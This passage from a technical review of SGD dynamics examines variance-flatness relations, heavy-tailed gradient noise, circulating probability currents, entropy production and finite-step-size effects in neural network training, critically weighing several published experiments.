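This is a Boltzmann distribution for Φ instead of the loss. If Tᵢ is proportional to hᵢ, Φ is a round bowl even where the loss is a long, narrow valley. Playing a recording of the training backwards would not distinguish this distribution from a Boltzmann distribution for the loss, but the fluctuation–dissipation test would, because it would measure a different temperature in each direction. If C and H have different eigenvectors, currents circulate and the state is no longer an equilibrium.

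### Do flat directions fluctuate least?

In *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, Feng and Tu (2020) trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons each on handwritten digits, at η = 0.1 and B = 50. Once the loss was changing only slowly, they recorded the 2,500 weights between the hidden layers for ten epochs. They then used principal component analysis to find a set of perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the weights had varied along each. The weights drifted steadily along the first direction and wandered randomly along the others.

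For each direction, they measured a flatness F, the width of the region in which the loss stays below e ≈ 2.7 times its value at the solution. The variance of the weights fell roughly as F⁻⁴ across several batch sizes and learning rates. Since F is proportional to one over the square root of the curvature, the variance grew roughly as the curvature squared. A Boltzmann distribution would give the opposite trend, with variance growing as F². *Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) calls the result counter-intuitive, and *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023) looks for a derivation from first principles in a simpler model.

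Feng and Tu's own explanation gives F⁻², and they attribute the discrepancy to approximations in their theory. In that theory, the weights take much longer to settle than the recording lasts, so the variance measures how fast they diffuse, not how far they would eventually spread. If the noise is proportional to curvature, the weights diffuse faster in steep directions, and a short recording shows an F⁻² law even if every direction would end up with the same variance. The relation could therefore be an effect of the short recording time.

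Kühn and Rosenow also challenge the choice of directions. Principal component analysis picks out the directions in which one particular run happened to wander most, so it can find differences where none exist. They simulated SGD in a 2,500-dimensional bowl with equal curvature and equal noise in every direction. After 12,000 steps, the variances were strongly unequal along the principal components but equal along the original coordinates. In one layer of a small convolutional network, they found that the variance grew as the curvature to the power 1.54 along the principal components, but to the power 1.02 along the eigenvectors of the Hessian. This suggests that principal component analysis inflated Feng and Tu's exponent, though Kühn and Rosenow didn't rerun the original experiment.

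An exponent of about 1 still contradicts equal spread. Kühn and Rosenow trace this exponent to the shuffling of the data, which makes the gradient errors over an epoch add up to zero if the weights barely move. A kick in one direction therefore makes later kicks in the opposite direction slightly more likely. In a steep direction, the effect of each kick on the weights decays long before the epoch ends, so this correlation barely changes the variance. In a flat direction, the effect lasts long enough for later kicks to cancel it. Without momentum, the variance in a flat direction is about η²cM/(6B), where M is the number of batches per epoch. The curvature no longer appears in the denominator, so if c is proportional to curvature, the variance is too.

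They tested this on a network of about 137,000 weights trained on CIFAR-10, following it for 20 epochs along the 5,000 steepest directions. Only about 35 of these were steep enough for the theory to predict equal variance. In the others, the variance grew as the curvature to the power 1.08. When they drew examples with replacement instead of shuffling, the variance stayed constant over a much wider range of curvatures. It still fell in the flattest directions, which they attribute to the limited length of the recording.

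This is good evidence that shuffling matters, but the weights were not stationary. Kühn and Rosenow had to subtract a steady drift before computing the variances, and they warn that over longer periods the drift stops being steady and may widen the spread in flat directions.

### Noise with very large kicks

So far only the covariance of the noise has mattered, but a few enormous kicks can have the same covariance as many moderate ones. In *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019) argue that the noise has no finite covariance. They model it with a symmetric α-stable distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tail index α is greater than 0 and at most 2. At α = 2 the distribution is Gaussian. Below 2, the probability of a value near x falls off as 1/|x|^(α+1) for large |x|, and the variance is infinite. The central limit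 theorem then doesn't apply, and sums of such variables never become Gaussian.

To estimate α, they used the fact that the typical size of a sum of K independent draws grows as K^(1/α), which is √K for a Gaussian. They collected the noise on all the weights from many mini-batches into one list, summed it in blocks and compared the sizes of the sums with those of the individual values. Fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 gave α between 1.1 and 1.2, and wide convolutional networks gave 1.0 to 1.1. Larger batches didn't bring α any closer to the Gaussian value of 2.

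With noise like this, the weights follow a Lévy flight, making small movements interrupted by long jumps. A stationary distribution can still exist if the loss rises steeply enough far away, but it is not a Boltzmann distribution. For two valleys separated by a barrier, Şimşekli and colleagues show that in the limit of weak noise the second valley is (m₂/m₁)^α times as probable as the first, where m₁ and m₂ are the distances from each minimum to the barrier. At α = 1.1, a minimum twice as far from the barrier gets about 2.1 times the probability, regardless of how deep the valleys are. The weights can jump over a barrier without climbing it, so its height has little effect on the escape time.

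Such a state also violates detailed balance, because its motion looks different in reverse. The parameters jump suddenly away from a minimum and then slide gradually back, so a reversed recording would show them climbing gradually and returning suddenly.

The variance can't literally be infinite for a finite training set. At any fixed setting of the weights there are only finitely many mini-batches, so the noise has a maximum size and its variance is finite. A stable distribution can at best describe the noise up to some size. If the variance were effectively infinite during training, the average of |g|² in Yaida's stationarity relation would keep jumping, but it settled in Yaida's two small networks.

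Critics soon raised another problem, that the estimates combine noise from different weights. Suppose the noise on every weight is exactly Gaussian, but its standard deviation is 1 for 99% of the weights and 100 for the remaining 1%. If both kinds of weight are spread evenly across blocks of 1,000 values, the estimator gives α ≈ 1.2, even though the correct answer for every weight is 2. Correlations between weights can also lower the estimate. Larger batches would hardly change the estimate, since they shrink all the standard deviations by the same factor. The insensitivity to batch size is therefore weak evidence against Gaussian noise.

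Battash and Lindenbaum (2023) accepted this objection in *Revisiting the Noise Model of Stochastic Gradient Descent* and looked at one weight at a time. They sampled 150 weights from each of several trained networks, collected the noise on each weight over many mini-batches, and measured how far the best-fitting curves were from the data.

| Network | Batch size | Gaussian | Stable, one α for all weights | Stable, separate α for each weight |
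|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 400 | 1.39 | 1.55 | 0.65 |
| ResNet34 | 400 | 1.58 | 2.31 | 1.15 |
| ResNet50 | 400 | 1.42 | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| BERT | 8 | 2.15 | 1.98 | 0.71 |
| BERT | 32 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

The numbers are squared errors multiplied by ten, so lower is better. A separate α for each weight fits best everywhere, and Battash and Lindenbaum conclude that the noise is heavy-tailed. However, the comparison favours that model because the stable family includes the Gaussian and has an extra parameter to adjust. A single α for all weights, as in the original theory, fits the three ResNets worse than a Gaussian does. The results are good evidence that individual weights have non-Gaussian noise and that this noise differs between weights. They do little to establish infinite variance, because a squared error over the whole curve depends mostly on the middle, where most of the data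 lie, and very little on the far tails.

### Heavy tails from ordinary kicks

The weights can have a heavy-tailed distribution even if the noise at each point is Gaussian, provided that it gets stronger away from the minimum. In linear regression it does, because the errors grow with the distance. Let c(θ) = c₀ + c₁θ² in a one-dimensional bowl of curvature h. Setting the probability current to zero in the continuous equation gives

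p(θ) ∝ (c₀ + c₁θ²)^(−1 − hB/(ηc₁)).

This distribution has a power-law tail with index 1 + 2hB/(ηc₁), and its variance is finite only if ηc₁ < 2hB. Raising η/B therefore widens the distribution and makes its tails heavier. There is still no current, so this is another equilibrium that is not the Boltzmann distribution of the loss.

Large steps can have the same effect. Suppose the curvature on a mini-batch is 0.5 or 2.5 with equal probability, the learning rate is 1, and each step also adds a small Gaussian kick. Gradient descent on the average curvature of 1.5 multiplies the weight by −0.5 each step and settles quickly. SGD multiplies it by 0.5 or by −1.5. One step of each kind shrinks the weight to 0.75 of its size, so a stationary distribution exists. But the chance that ten steps in a row all multiply by −1.5 is 1 in 1,024, and when they do, the weight grows 58-fold. Harry Kesten showed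 in 1973 that the tail index of such a process is the α for which the average of |multiplier|^α equals one. Here α = 1, so the variance is infinite even though every kick is Gaussian. In 2020 Liam Hodgkinson and Michael Mahoney, and separately Mert Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues, proposed that this kind of multiplicative noise causes the heavy tails in SGD.

*Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) reports that mini-batch noise generally grew with the size of the full gradient, both in a CIFAR network and in a language model of 287 million parameters. Since the gradient usually grows away from a minimum, this roughly supports the premise that the noise does too. The measurements don't show that the noise grows strongly enough to make the variance of the weights infinite.

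### Language models and rare words

Recent measurements on language models show heavy tails. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) plots the noise on individual weights of nanoGPT, a small language model, and finds more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce. In a 70-million-parameter model trained on 1.4 billion tokens of web text, the measurements in *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon* (2026) are consistent with a tail index of about 1.5. *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* estimates an index of 1.18 to 1.27 for one type of weight matrix in its language model, but it pools the entries of each matrix, so the estimate may be too low for the reason given above.

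None of these indices proves that the variance is infinite. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) fits an infinite-variance model directly to the size of the gradient error in language-model fine-tuning. At each checkpoint it uses 1,239 mini-batches from one data set and 420 from another. Even a perfect fit to samples of that size would give no evidence about errors larger than the largest one observed.

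The heavy tails in gradient noise may come from the training text. *On Surprising Effectiveness of Masking Updates in Adaptive Optimizers* (2026) links the tails to heavy-tailed data, citing work by Frederik Kunstner and colleagues. In a simplified model of transformer training, giving the inputs a heavier-tailed distribution was enough to produce heavy-tailed gradient noise. Word frequencies are heavy-tailed, since a few words are extremely common and many are rare.

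A word that makes up one in a million tokens appears in about 1% of batches of 10,000 tokens. The output weights for that word get a large push from those batches and a tiny one from the rest. This noise has a long tail, but its variance is finite. With batches of 10 million tokens, the word would appear about ten times per batch, and the noise would be close to Gaussian. Even rarer words would still produce occasional large pushes.

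If this explanation is right, a Lévy flight isn't necessary to explain the heavy tails in language models, and the covariance equation can still describe the models' fluctuations near a minimum. But rare words contribute little curvature, so under plain SGD their weights take far longer to settle than those of common words, and training may stop long before the rare words' weights become stationary.

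## Circulating currents and entropy production in trained networks

Near a minimum, mini-batch noise can produce a different temperature in each direction without driving a probability current, provided that the noise and the curvature have the same eigenvectors. But this condition isn't guaranteed, and if the components of single-example gradients along a steep direction and a flat one are correlated, probability circulates in the plane of those two directions and the steady state is not an equilibrium.

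### When noise and curvature commute

Let X be the displacement of the weights from a minimum with Hessian H. If the noise is constant nearby, SGD approximately follows

dX = −HX dt + √(2D) dW,

where D = ηC/(2B) is the diffusion matrix. The stationary distribution p is a Gaussian whose covariance Σ satisfies HΣ + ΣH = 2D, and its probability current is

J = −QΣ⁻¹X p(X), with Q = HΣ − D.

The current vanishes everywhere only if HΣ = D. Since D is symmetric, HΣ must then equal its transpose ΣH, so H commutes with Σ and therefore with D. Conversely, if H and D commute, Σ = H⁻¹D solves the covariance equation and makes the current zero. Detailed balance therefore holds exactly when HD = DH, which for symmetric matrices means that they share a full set of eigenvectors. Godrèche and Luck (2018), in *Characterising the nonequilibrium stationary states of Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes*, show more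 generally that the product of the drift matrix and D must be symmetric, even when the force has no underlying potential.

In coordinates along the eigenvectors of H, with curvatures hᵢ, the leftover matrix has a simple form:

Qᵢⱼ = Dᵢⱼ(hᵢ − hⱼ)/(hᵢ + hⱼ).

A current circulates between two directions only if their noise is correlated and their curvatures differ. Curvatures in trained networks span orders of magnitude, so the fraction is often close to 1 or −1, and whether a current circulates depends mainly on the noise correlations. Strang (2024) points out in *A Theoretical Review of Area Production Rates as Test Statistics* that almost all processes of this type violate detailed balance, because two matrices chosen at random don't commute. In SGD, however, the noise covariance C is roughly proportional to the Hessian H near a good fit, and exact proportionality would leave no current.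 A real network's distance from equilibrium therefore depends on how far C is from being proportional to H.

### A circulating current in two weights

Take two weights with

H = diag(1, 3) and D = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]].

The kicks to the two weights have a correlation of 0.5. The covariance equation gives Σᵢⱼ = 2Dᵢⱼ/(hᵢ + hⱼ), so

Σ = [[1, 0.25], [0.25, 1/3]] and Q = HΣ − D = [[0, −0.25], [0.25, 0]].

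The antisymmetric matrix Q makes probability flow clockwise along ellipses of equal density, completing one circuit in about 13 units of time, or 1,300 steps at η = 0.01.

No single run would trace such an ellipse, because the weights' positions become largely uncorrelated with their earlier values long before a lap is over. This takes one unit of time for the first weight and a third of a unit for the second. The current is a slight bias in the weights' random motion. It arises because, after a random kick that moves both weights, the steep weight returns first and the flat one follows, which makes the return path curved. A recording of this played backwards would show the flat weight moving away first.

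The correlation test from the first section, which compares one weight now with the other weight later, detects the bias. The covariance between the steep weight now and the flat weight one unit later is 0.25e⁻¹ ≈ 0.092, while the covariance between the flat weight now and the steep weight one unit later is 0.25e⁻³ ≈ 0.012. At equilibrium the two covariances would be equal.

Entropy production measures how easily an observer could tell the direction of time from a recording. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of a recording's probability to that of the same recording reversed. Godrèche and Luck's formula for its rate, −tr(D⁻¹HQ), gives 1/3 per unit of time in this example. After nine units of time, the average logarithm is 3, which corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of the correct direction.

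### Chaudhari and Soatto's implicit potential

The best-known argument that deep networks are out of equilibrium comes from Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Performs Variational Inference, Converges to Limit Cycles*. They allow the noise covariance C to vary with θ and assume that SGD has exactly one steady state, p_ss. With ε = η/(2B), they define an implicit potential

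Φ(θ) = −ε log p_ss(θ),

so the steady state is a Boltzmann distribution for Φ by construction. They then prove that training steadily lowers the free energy

F(p) = ⟨Φ⟩ − εS(p),

where p is the current distribution over weights, the brackets average over p, and S is its entropy. The first term favours weights with low Φ, and the second favours a spread-out distribution. F reaches its minimum at p_ss. Variational inference, a method for approximating Bayesian posteriors, minimises a functional of the same form. In this sense SGD performs variational inference with a uniform prior, but for Φ instead of the loss.

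Chaudhari and Soatto show that Φ matches the loss, up to a constant factor, only if the noise is isotropic. In a quadratic bowl with constant noise, a Boltzmann distribution of the loss has Σ = TH⁻¹, and substituting this into the covariance equation gives isotropic noise, D = TI.

For other kinds of noise, they split the downhill force into parts:

−∇L = −C∇Φ + ε∇·C + j.

The first two terms alone would produce an equilibrium with the same distribution p_ss. The remaining force j equals the probability current divided by p_ss, so it is zero exactly when detailed balance holds. Chaudhari and Soatto assume that j has zero divergence, and they conclude that the most likely paths follow dθ/dt = j(θ) around closed loops. They also conclude that the most probable weights are at minima of Φ rather than minima of the loss, and that the gap between the two grows with η/B. In one of their examples,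 SGD circles a saddle point.

Even extremely anisotropic noise drives no current if its covariance commutes with the Hessian, so Chaudhari and Soatto go too far in stating that the current j is nonzero whenever the noise is anisotropic.

The assumption of a single steady state is doubtful for these networks. It requires weight decay or something similar to keep the weights from growing without bound, and noise that connects different regions of weight space. If the loss is flat along some direction and the noise never pushes that way, the weights keep their initial value along that direction, and each initial value leads to its own steady state.

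The zero-divergence assumption holds automatically in a quadratic bowl with constant noise, where the flow follows contours of equal probability. In general, stationarity requires only that ∇·(j p_ss) = 0, so the flow may cross contours as long as it speeds up where the probability is lower. Chaudhari and Soatto's own saddle-point example breaks the assumption. They choose Φ = (x₁² − 1)²/4 + x₂²/2 and add a rotating force whose divergence is proportional to x₁x₂(2 − x₁²). The example also isn't SGD on any loss, because it uses isotropic noise, and a true gradient with isotropic noise would produce no current.

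The free-energy theorem holds without this assumption because F measures how far p is from the steady state. Up to a constant, F is ε times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to p_ss, which never increases in any memoryless random process. The closed loops are less certain, since even a flow with zero divergence need not return to its starting point in more than two dimensions. The two-weight example also shows that noise can make the weights' position nearly independent of where they started long before they complete a loop.

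### Noise rank and Fourier spectra

Chaudhari and Soatto computed C for small networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The rank of C was 0.3% to 2% of the number of weights, and its eigenvalue spectrum looked almost the same after 20%, 40% and 100% of training. The rank counts eigenvalues above a cutoff that depends on numerical precision. In single precision, with 20,000 weights, the cutoff would be about 0.2% of the largest eigenvalue, so the other directions may have weak noise instead of none. The measurement is convincing evidence against isotropic noise, but it doesn't establish currents, which would require comparing the eigenvectors of C with those of H. If the directions with little noise are also flat, a low rank also makes a single steady state less likely.

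To look for loops in the path of the weights, Chaudhari and Soatto trained a network with 16 hidden units on 30,000 MNIST images, shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, from five of the ten digit classes. The run lasted 100,000 epochs. They discarded the first 1,000, held the learning rate at 0.001 and saved the weights once per epoch. The Fourier spectrum of the changes between epochs had extra power at low frequencies, though no sharp peaks, and each weight stayed correlated with its own past over very long lags. They interpret this as periodic motion that nonlinearity has spread across frequencies.

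Slow drift would look much the same. They compare the autocorrelations with those of Brownian motion, which they say decay quickly, but this is true only of the individual steps. A Brownian particle's position stays correlated with its past for a large part of any recording. The length of the full gradient also fell by about a factor of three over the run, so the distribution may still have been changing.

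Fourier spectra are a poor test for these currents because, in a quadratic bowl with constant noise and no momentum, every autocorrelation is a sum of decaying exponentials, no matter how strong the circulation is. The two-weight example, for instance, has a current but no period. The run is good evidence that the network kept moving for a very long time, but not that it moved in loops.

### Momentum and rotation in phase space

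Kunin and colleagues studied another source of circulation, the inertia that momentum gives the weights. They model SGD with an underdamped Langevin equation, which describes a particle with mass:

(η/2)(2 − μ) θ̈ + μ θ̇ = −∇L(θ) − λθ + √(η/B) C^(1/2) ξ(t).

Dots are time derivatives, λ is the weight decay, ξ is white noise, and each step keeps a fraction 1 − μ of the previous one. The particle has mass η(2 − μ)/2 and friction μ. With the usual momentum of 0.9 (μ = 0.1) and a learning rate of 0.0001, it oscillates in directions with curvature above about 26 and returns slowly, without oscillating, in flatter ones.

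Kunin and colleagues solve this equation exactly for linear regression, assuming that C is constant and commutes with H. The steady state is a Boltzmann distribution for a modified loss that depends on both position and velocity v. If C is proportional to H and weight decay is negligible, the position part has the same curvature in every direction, which agrees with the equal spread we derived without inertia in the previous section. The velocity part is proportional to vᵀH⁻¹v, so the weights move fastest in steep directions.

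They tested this by continuing to train a trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet. They projected its path onto the steepest and thirtieth-steepest directions of the Hessian, whose curvatures differed by a factor of about 6. The path spread about equally in both directions, whereas a Boltzmann distribution of the loss would have been about 2.4 times wider in the flatter one. The comparison is qualitative and covers only one plane, but it fits the measurements of noise and curvature in other networks.

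The model also predicts the average squared length of a step:

η²σ² tr(H)/(Bμ(2 − μ)),

where C = σ²H. Kunin and colleagues estimated σ² tr(H) from one ResNet-18 run, and the formula then accurately predicted the step lengths in runs with other learning rates, batch sizes and momentum settings. This is good evidence that the total noise barely depends on these settings late in training. But the formula contains only the total noise, so the match reveals nothing about its direction or about currents.

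### What the power law shows

The five ImageNet networks from the first section kept moving after their performance had converged, and their squared distance from the starting weights grew as kᶜ, where k is the number of steps. Ordinary diffusion has c = 1. A smaller exponent means later steps partly undo earlier ones, and a larger one means the motion tends to keep its direction. Both cases are called anomalous diffusion. In ResNet-18, Kunin and colleagues made c less than or greater than 1 by changing the learning rate, batch size or momentum. Raising the learning rate lowered c. They attribute this to oscillation, because larger steps make more directions underdamped and the velocity in those directions keeps changing sign. Batch size affected c irregularly, although the damping doesn't depend on it.

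We can't tell from the exponent whether the weights were stationary. Even in a steady state, the weights of a network with a wide range of curvatures can appear to follow a power law with c below 1 for a while, because they stop spreading early along steep directions while still spreading along flat ones. Steady drift pushes c towards 2.

### Rotation is not always irreversible

Kunin and colleagues also plotted position against velocity along each of the same two Hessian eigenvectors. Both plots showed noisy clockwise rotation, at different rates. The researchers describe the state as having broken detailed balance.

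In such a plot, anything that fluctuates around a fixed value rotates clockwise on average, because position increases when velocity is positive and decreases when it is negative. The pendulum from the first section does so even at thermal equilibrium. *Thermodynamics of the General Diffusion Process* (2014) identifies the circulation of such a system with the frictionless motion of mechanics, weighted by the stationary probability. A film of the motion played backwards also shows clockwise rotation, because reversing the film reverses the velocities too.

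The current that Kunin and colleagues derive consists entirely of this frictionless motion. They assume that C and H share eigenvectors, so each direction is a separate oscillator with temperature ηcᵢ/(2Bμ), where cᵢ is the noise variance along it. Each oscillator is reversible if reversing time also flips the velocities, and so is the whole collection. The steady state in this model therefore produces no entropy, despite its currents. Irreversible circulation would require noise correlated between directions of different curvature, which the assumption rules out. The different rates of rotation do support the prediction that the Hessian sets the frequencies.

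Kunin and colleagues also dispute the closed loops. Even without noise, the combined path closes only if all the oscillators' frequencies are in whole-number ratios. With many unrelated curvatures, such ratios are very unlikely, and the path would instead gradually fill a surface.

### Measuring the circulation directly

*Machine learning in and out of equilibrium* (Adhikari, Kabakçıoğlu and colleagues, 2023) reports measurements of irreversible currents in SGD without momentum. The argument starts from the Einstein relation in physics, by which a particle's mobility (its speed per unit force) must be proportional to its diffusion matrix, because the same molecules cause both the friction and the random kicks. In SGD, the mobility is the learning rate η in every direction, while the mini-batches determine the diffusion. The relation therefore fails unless the noise is isotropic, and Adhikari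 and colleagues conclude that SGD ends in a non-equilibrium steady state.

Again, the failure of this relation for the original loss doesn't guarantee currents, and their own "earthquake model" is a counterexample. At each step it shifts the whole landscape by a random amount of size ζ before computing the gradient. The noise in each direction is then proportional to the curvature, and the weights end up with variance ηζ²h/2 in a direction of curvature h. The model violates the Einstein relation for the original loss but satisfies it for another landscape, whose Hessian is H⁻¹, and is at equilibrium on that landscape. Flat directions fluctuate least in this model, so the pattern Feng and Tu found can arise without any current.

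To detect currents, Adhikari and colleagues record the area that the path sweeps out in the plane of two weights. Over a short time the path adds

½(xᵢ dxⱼ − xⱼ dxᵢ),

with counterclockwise motion counting as positive. In a steady state the average rate is Qᵢⱼ, so the two-weight example sweeps out 0.25 units of area clockwise per unit of time. The method needs recordings of only two weights and no model of the rest. Strang warns that a finite recording of an equilibrium process also sweeps out some area by chance, so a nonzero value means little until one compares it with its expected scatter. Strang also shows how best to combine the areas from all the planes, as a weighted sum of their squares that estimates the entropy production rate.

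Adhikari and colleagues tested their theory on two small models with weight decay:

| | Regression | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Two tanh neurons | Linear classifier |
| Trainable parameters | 7 | 490 |
| Training examples | 200 | 60,000 |
| Batch size | 10 | 100 |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ |

The simulations ran for between ten million and a hundred million steps. For both models, the covariances and the areas closely matched the predictions from H and D, including the nonzero circulation. This is direct evidence that mini-batch noise alone can drive irreversible currents.

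This evidence also comes from very favourable cases. The linear classifier has a quadratic loss, as the theory assumes. The regression network has a curved loss landscape, but the tiny learning rate kept the network close to one minimum. Adhikari and colleagues call that minimum unique, but swapping the two neurons or flipping their signs gives seven others with the same loss, so the steady state is local to one of the eight. Ten million steps on MNIST is nearly 17,000 epochs, far longer than ordinary training.

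### Fluctuation theorems

Let σ be the entropy produced along one recorded path, the logarithm of the path's probability divided by that of its reverse. Averaging e^(−σ) over all paths adds up the probabilities of all the reversed paths, and these sum to one:

⟨e^(−σ)⟩ = 1.

This is the integral fluctuation theorem, and it implies that the average of σ can't be negative. The detailed fluctuation theorem compares individual values:

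P(−σ)/P(σ) = e^(−σ).

Paths that produce 2 units of entropy are therefore about 7.4 times as common as paths that consume 2 units.

Adhikari and colleagues checked both theorems on paths of one to three steps. The average of e^(−σ) was within 0.02% of one for regression and within 2% for MNIST. They tested the detailed theorem on the regression network, and it held within the error bars. The mean entropy production was positive in both models and grew with path length as predicted.

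The check of the integral theorem is weaker evidence of a non-equilibrium state than it looks. If the noise is Gaussian with the assumed covariance, the formula used for σ makes the theorem's average equal one from any starting point, stationary or not. Passing the check therefore mainly confirms the noise model. The positive entropy production and the measured areas are better evidence, since both would average zero at equilibrium.

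### Sampling without replacement

Because shuffling makes the batches within an epoch depend on one another, Adhikari and colleagues follow the weights from the end of one epoch to the end of the next. Most of the gradient errors cancel over that time, as in Kühn and Rosenow's account, and what remains comes from the change in the gradients as the weights move. With n batches per epoch and diffusion matrix D for a single step with independent batches, the diffusion over a whole epoch is about

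(η²n³/12) HDH.

Compared with n independent steps, this multiplies the noise in a direction of curvature h by (ηnh)²/12. If an epoch moves the weights 3.5% of the way back to the minimum, the factor is about 1/10,000. In both models, the measured covariances were about 10,000 times smaller than with independent batches. The weights vary more within an epoch, because the errors haven't yet cancelled.

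Shuffling also moves the centre of the distribution slightly away from the minimum of the loss, by an amount that grows with η. It doesn't restore equilibrium, because HDH commutes with H only if D does. A smaller circulation persists, which Adhikari and colleagues measured. Two runs with the same loss, learning rate and batch size can therefore have very different steady states if their data loaders pick examples differently. A theory based only on the loss and a temperature can't account for this difference.

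### Dissipation and the speed of learning

Training also produces entropy on its way to a steady state, even if that state is an equilibrium. Huang and Deng associate high entropy production early in training with the erasure of the random initial weights. They suggest an analogy with Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. They regard a quantitative version for practical training as an open problem.

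*A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) derives a lower bound on this transient entropy production, which it calls an "Epistemic Speed Limit". The bound applies to moving a distribution over weights from one shape to another in a fixed time. For Langevin dynamics at temperature T, the standard result of this kind is W²/(Tt), where t is the time available and W is the smallest root-mean-square distance the probability has to move. Halving the time doubles the minimum entropy production. According to the paper, entropy production doesn't directly determine final performance, but excessive production should show up as instability or poor reproducibility.

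A related limit concerns information instead of dissipation. *Speed limits for information acquisition in stochastic learning dynamics* (Kobayashi and Dechant, 2026) bounds how fast the weights can acquire information about the process that generated the data. The bound is larger when the average update depends strongly on that process, but noise in the same direction reduces the contribution from that dependence. In a one-parameter regression, the actual rate peaked at time 4.040, close to the 4.033 predicted from the bound. The paper's analysis near convergence assumes that noise and curvature share eigenvectors, so the limit applies even when no current circulates.

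The entropy production of actual SGD is usually infinite. A finite training set offers finitely many mini-batches, and usually none of them leads exactly back to the previous weights, so the reversed path has probability zero. This problem does not appear when the noise is modeled as Gaussian. Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*, avoid it by adding a little artificial Gaussian noise to each step, multiplying the entropy production by the variance of that noise, and then letting the noise shrink to zero. For an update −ηg, the result is about 2η²|g|², because undoing the step requires the noise to move the weights by about 2ηg, half to cancel another gradient step and half to return to the starting point. This quantity measures dissipation rather than circulation, and it is positive even for gradient descent without mini-batch noise,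 since discrete steps are themselves irreversible.

Ziyin and colleagues argue that training favours paths with low dissipation. They tested this on a two-layer transformer that learned to reverse sequences of 16 symbols, with 5% of the target symbols corrupted. After up to 1,000 steps with Adam, they raised or lowered the learning rate by a factor of five. The higher rate made the updates fluctuate less, whereas in a linear perceptron it made them fluctuate more. They attribute the difference to the transformer's many minima and flat directions, which let it move to a region with smaller fluctuations, while the perceptron has only one minimum. The result comes from one small network, and Adam's rescaling of each weight's step makes it harder to interpret, but it does show that raising the learning rate does not always act like raising a temperature.

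## Finite step sizes and oscillation without convergence

SGD updates the weights in discrete steps, whereas the Langevin equation describes continuous motion. In the earlier one-weight example, the continuous equation underestimated the variance by only about 5%. At higher learning rates the error has no upper limit. The weights can oscillate indefinitely even without sampling noise, when every step uses the whole training set.

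### The exact variance in a quadratic bowl

Take the loss L = ½hθ² again, and let σ² = c/B be the noise variance of a mini-batch gradient. Each SGD step is

θₖ₊₁ = (1 − ηh)θₖ − ηξₖ.

The new noise is independent of the current weight, so a step turns a variance v into (1 − ηh)²v + η²σ². In a stationary state the two must be equal, which gives

v = ησ²/(h(2 − ηh)).

The Langevin equation predicts T/h = ησ²/(2h), the same formula without the ηh in the bracket. With h = σ² = 1, the predictions separate quickly:

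| Learning rate η | Langevin variance | Exact variance | Correlation of successive positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 3 | −0.5 |
| 1.9 | 0.95 | 19 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | Grows without limit | None |

At η = 1, the gradient step moves the weight exactly to the minimum, and only the latest kick displaces it. Above η = 1, the weight overshoots and tends to land on the opposite side of the minimum. At η = 2, the gradient step leaves the weight as far from the minimum as it started, so the effect of each kick never fades and each step adds 4 to the variance.

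If the noise is Gaussian, the state at η = 1.5 is still an equilibrium, because a recording of it has the same statistics played forwards or backwards. But its temperature, hv = ησ²/(2 − ηh), depends on the curvature h. With equally strong noise in two directions of curvature 1 and 0.1, the temperatures are 3 and about 0.8. Even isotropic noise therefore produces a Boltzmann distribution of the loss only if ηh is small in every direction.

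For many weights, Liu and colleagues derive the exact covariance equation

HΣ + ΣH − ηHΣH = (η/B)C.

The continuous theory leaves out the third term. Their equation requires the noise to have a finite stationary covariance, but the noise need not be Gaussian or constant. They also solve the case with momentum. At the usual setting of 0.9, and with noise that shares the Hessian's eigenvectors, the exact variance is 1/(1 − ηh/3.8) times the Langevin value, so it diverges at ηh = 3.8 instead of at 2, as it does without momentum.

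### A modified loss for discrete steps

Part of the error can be repaired by changing the loss. The method, backward error analysis, looks for a smooth flow dθ/dt = f(θ) that passes through the points gradient descent visits. Over a time η, such a flow moves the weights by

ηf + (η²/2)(∇f)f + O(η³),

and this has to equal the step −η∇L. To lowest order f = −∇L, so (∇f)f = H∇L. Solving for f to the next order gives

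f = −∇L − (η/2)H∇L = −∇(L + (η/4)|∇L|²).

Gradient descent with step size η therefore follows the gradient flow of a slightly different loss, which penalises steep places. In a bowl with ηh = 0.5, one step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 0.5. Over the same time, gradient flow would multiply it by 0.61 on the original loss and by 0.54 on the modified loss.

The modified flow no longer approximates gradient descent when steps are large. If ηh = 2.5, gradient descent multiplies the displacement from the minimum by −1.5 at each step and diverges, while the modified flow converges to the minimum even faster than it does for smaller steps. Regis and Chewi (2026) point out in *Rod Flow* that, in one dimension, no first-order differential equation can pass through points that alternate in sign.

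Ziyin and colleagues show that the correction (η/4)|∇L|² also measures irreversibility. They reach it in four ways:

- The first is the discretisation error just derived.
- The second replaces each step by two steps of half the size, then halves those, and so on. The corrections needed to keep the path the same add up to η|∇L|² times 1/8 after one halving, 3/16 after two, and 1/4 in the limit.
- The third takes a step downhill and then the same kind of step with the sign of η reversed. In the bowl this multiplies the weight by (1 − ηh)(1 + ηh) = 1 − η²h², so it doesn't quite return to its starting point. The gap equals 2η times the gradient of the correction.
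- The fourth is the regularised entropy production from the previous section, which is 8η times the correction.

In their numerical runs the four agreed at small learning rates. They separated at larger ones, though all of them kept rising with η.

### When the differential equation tracks SGD

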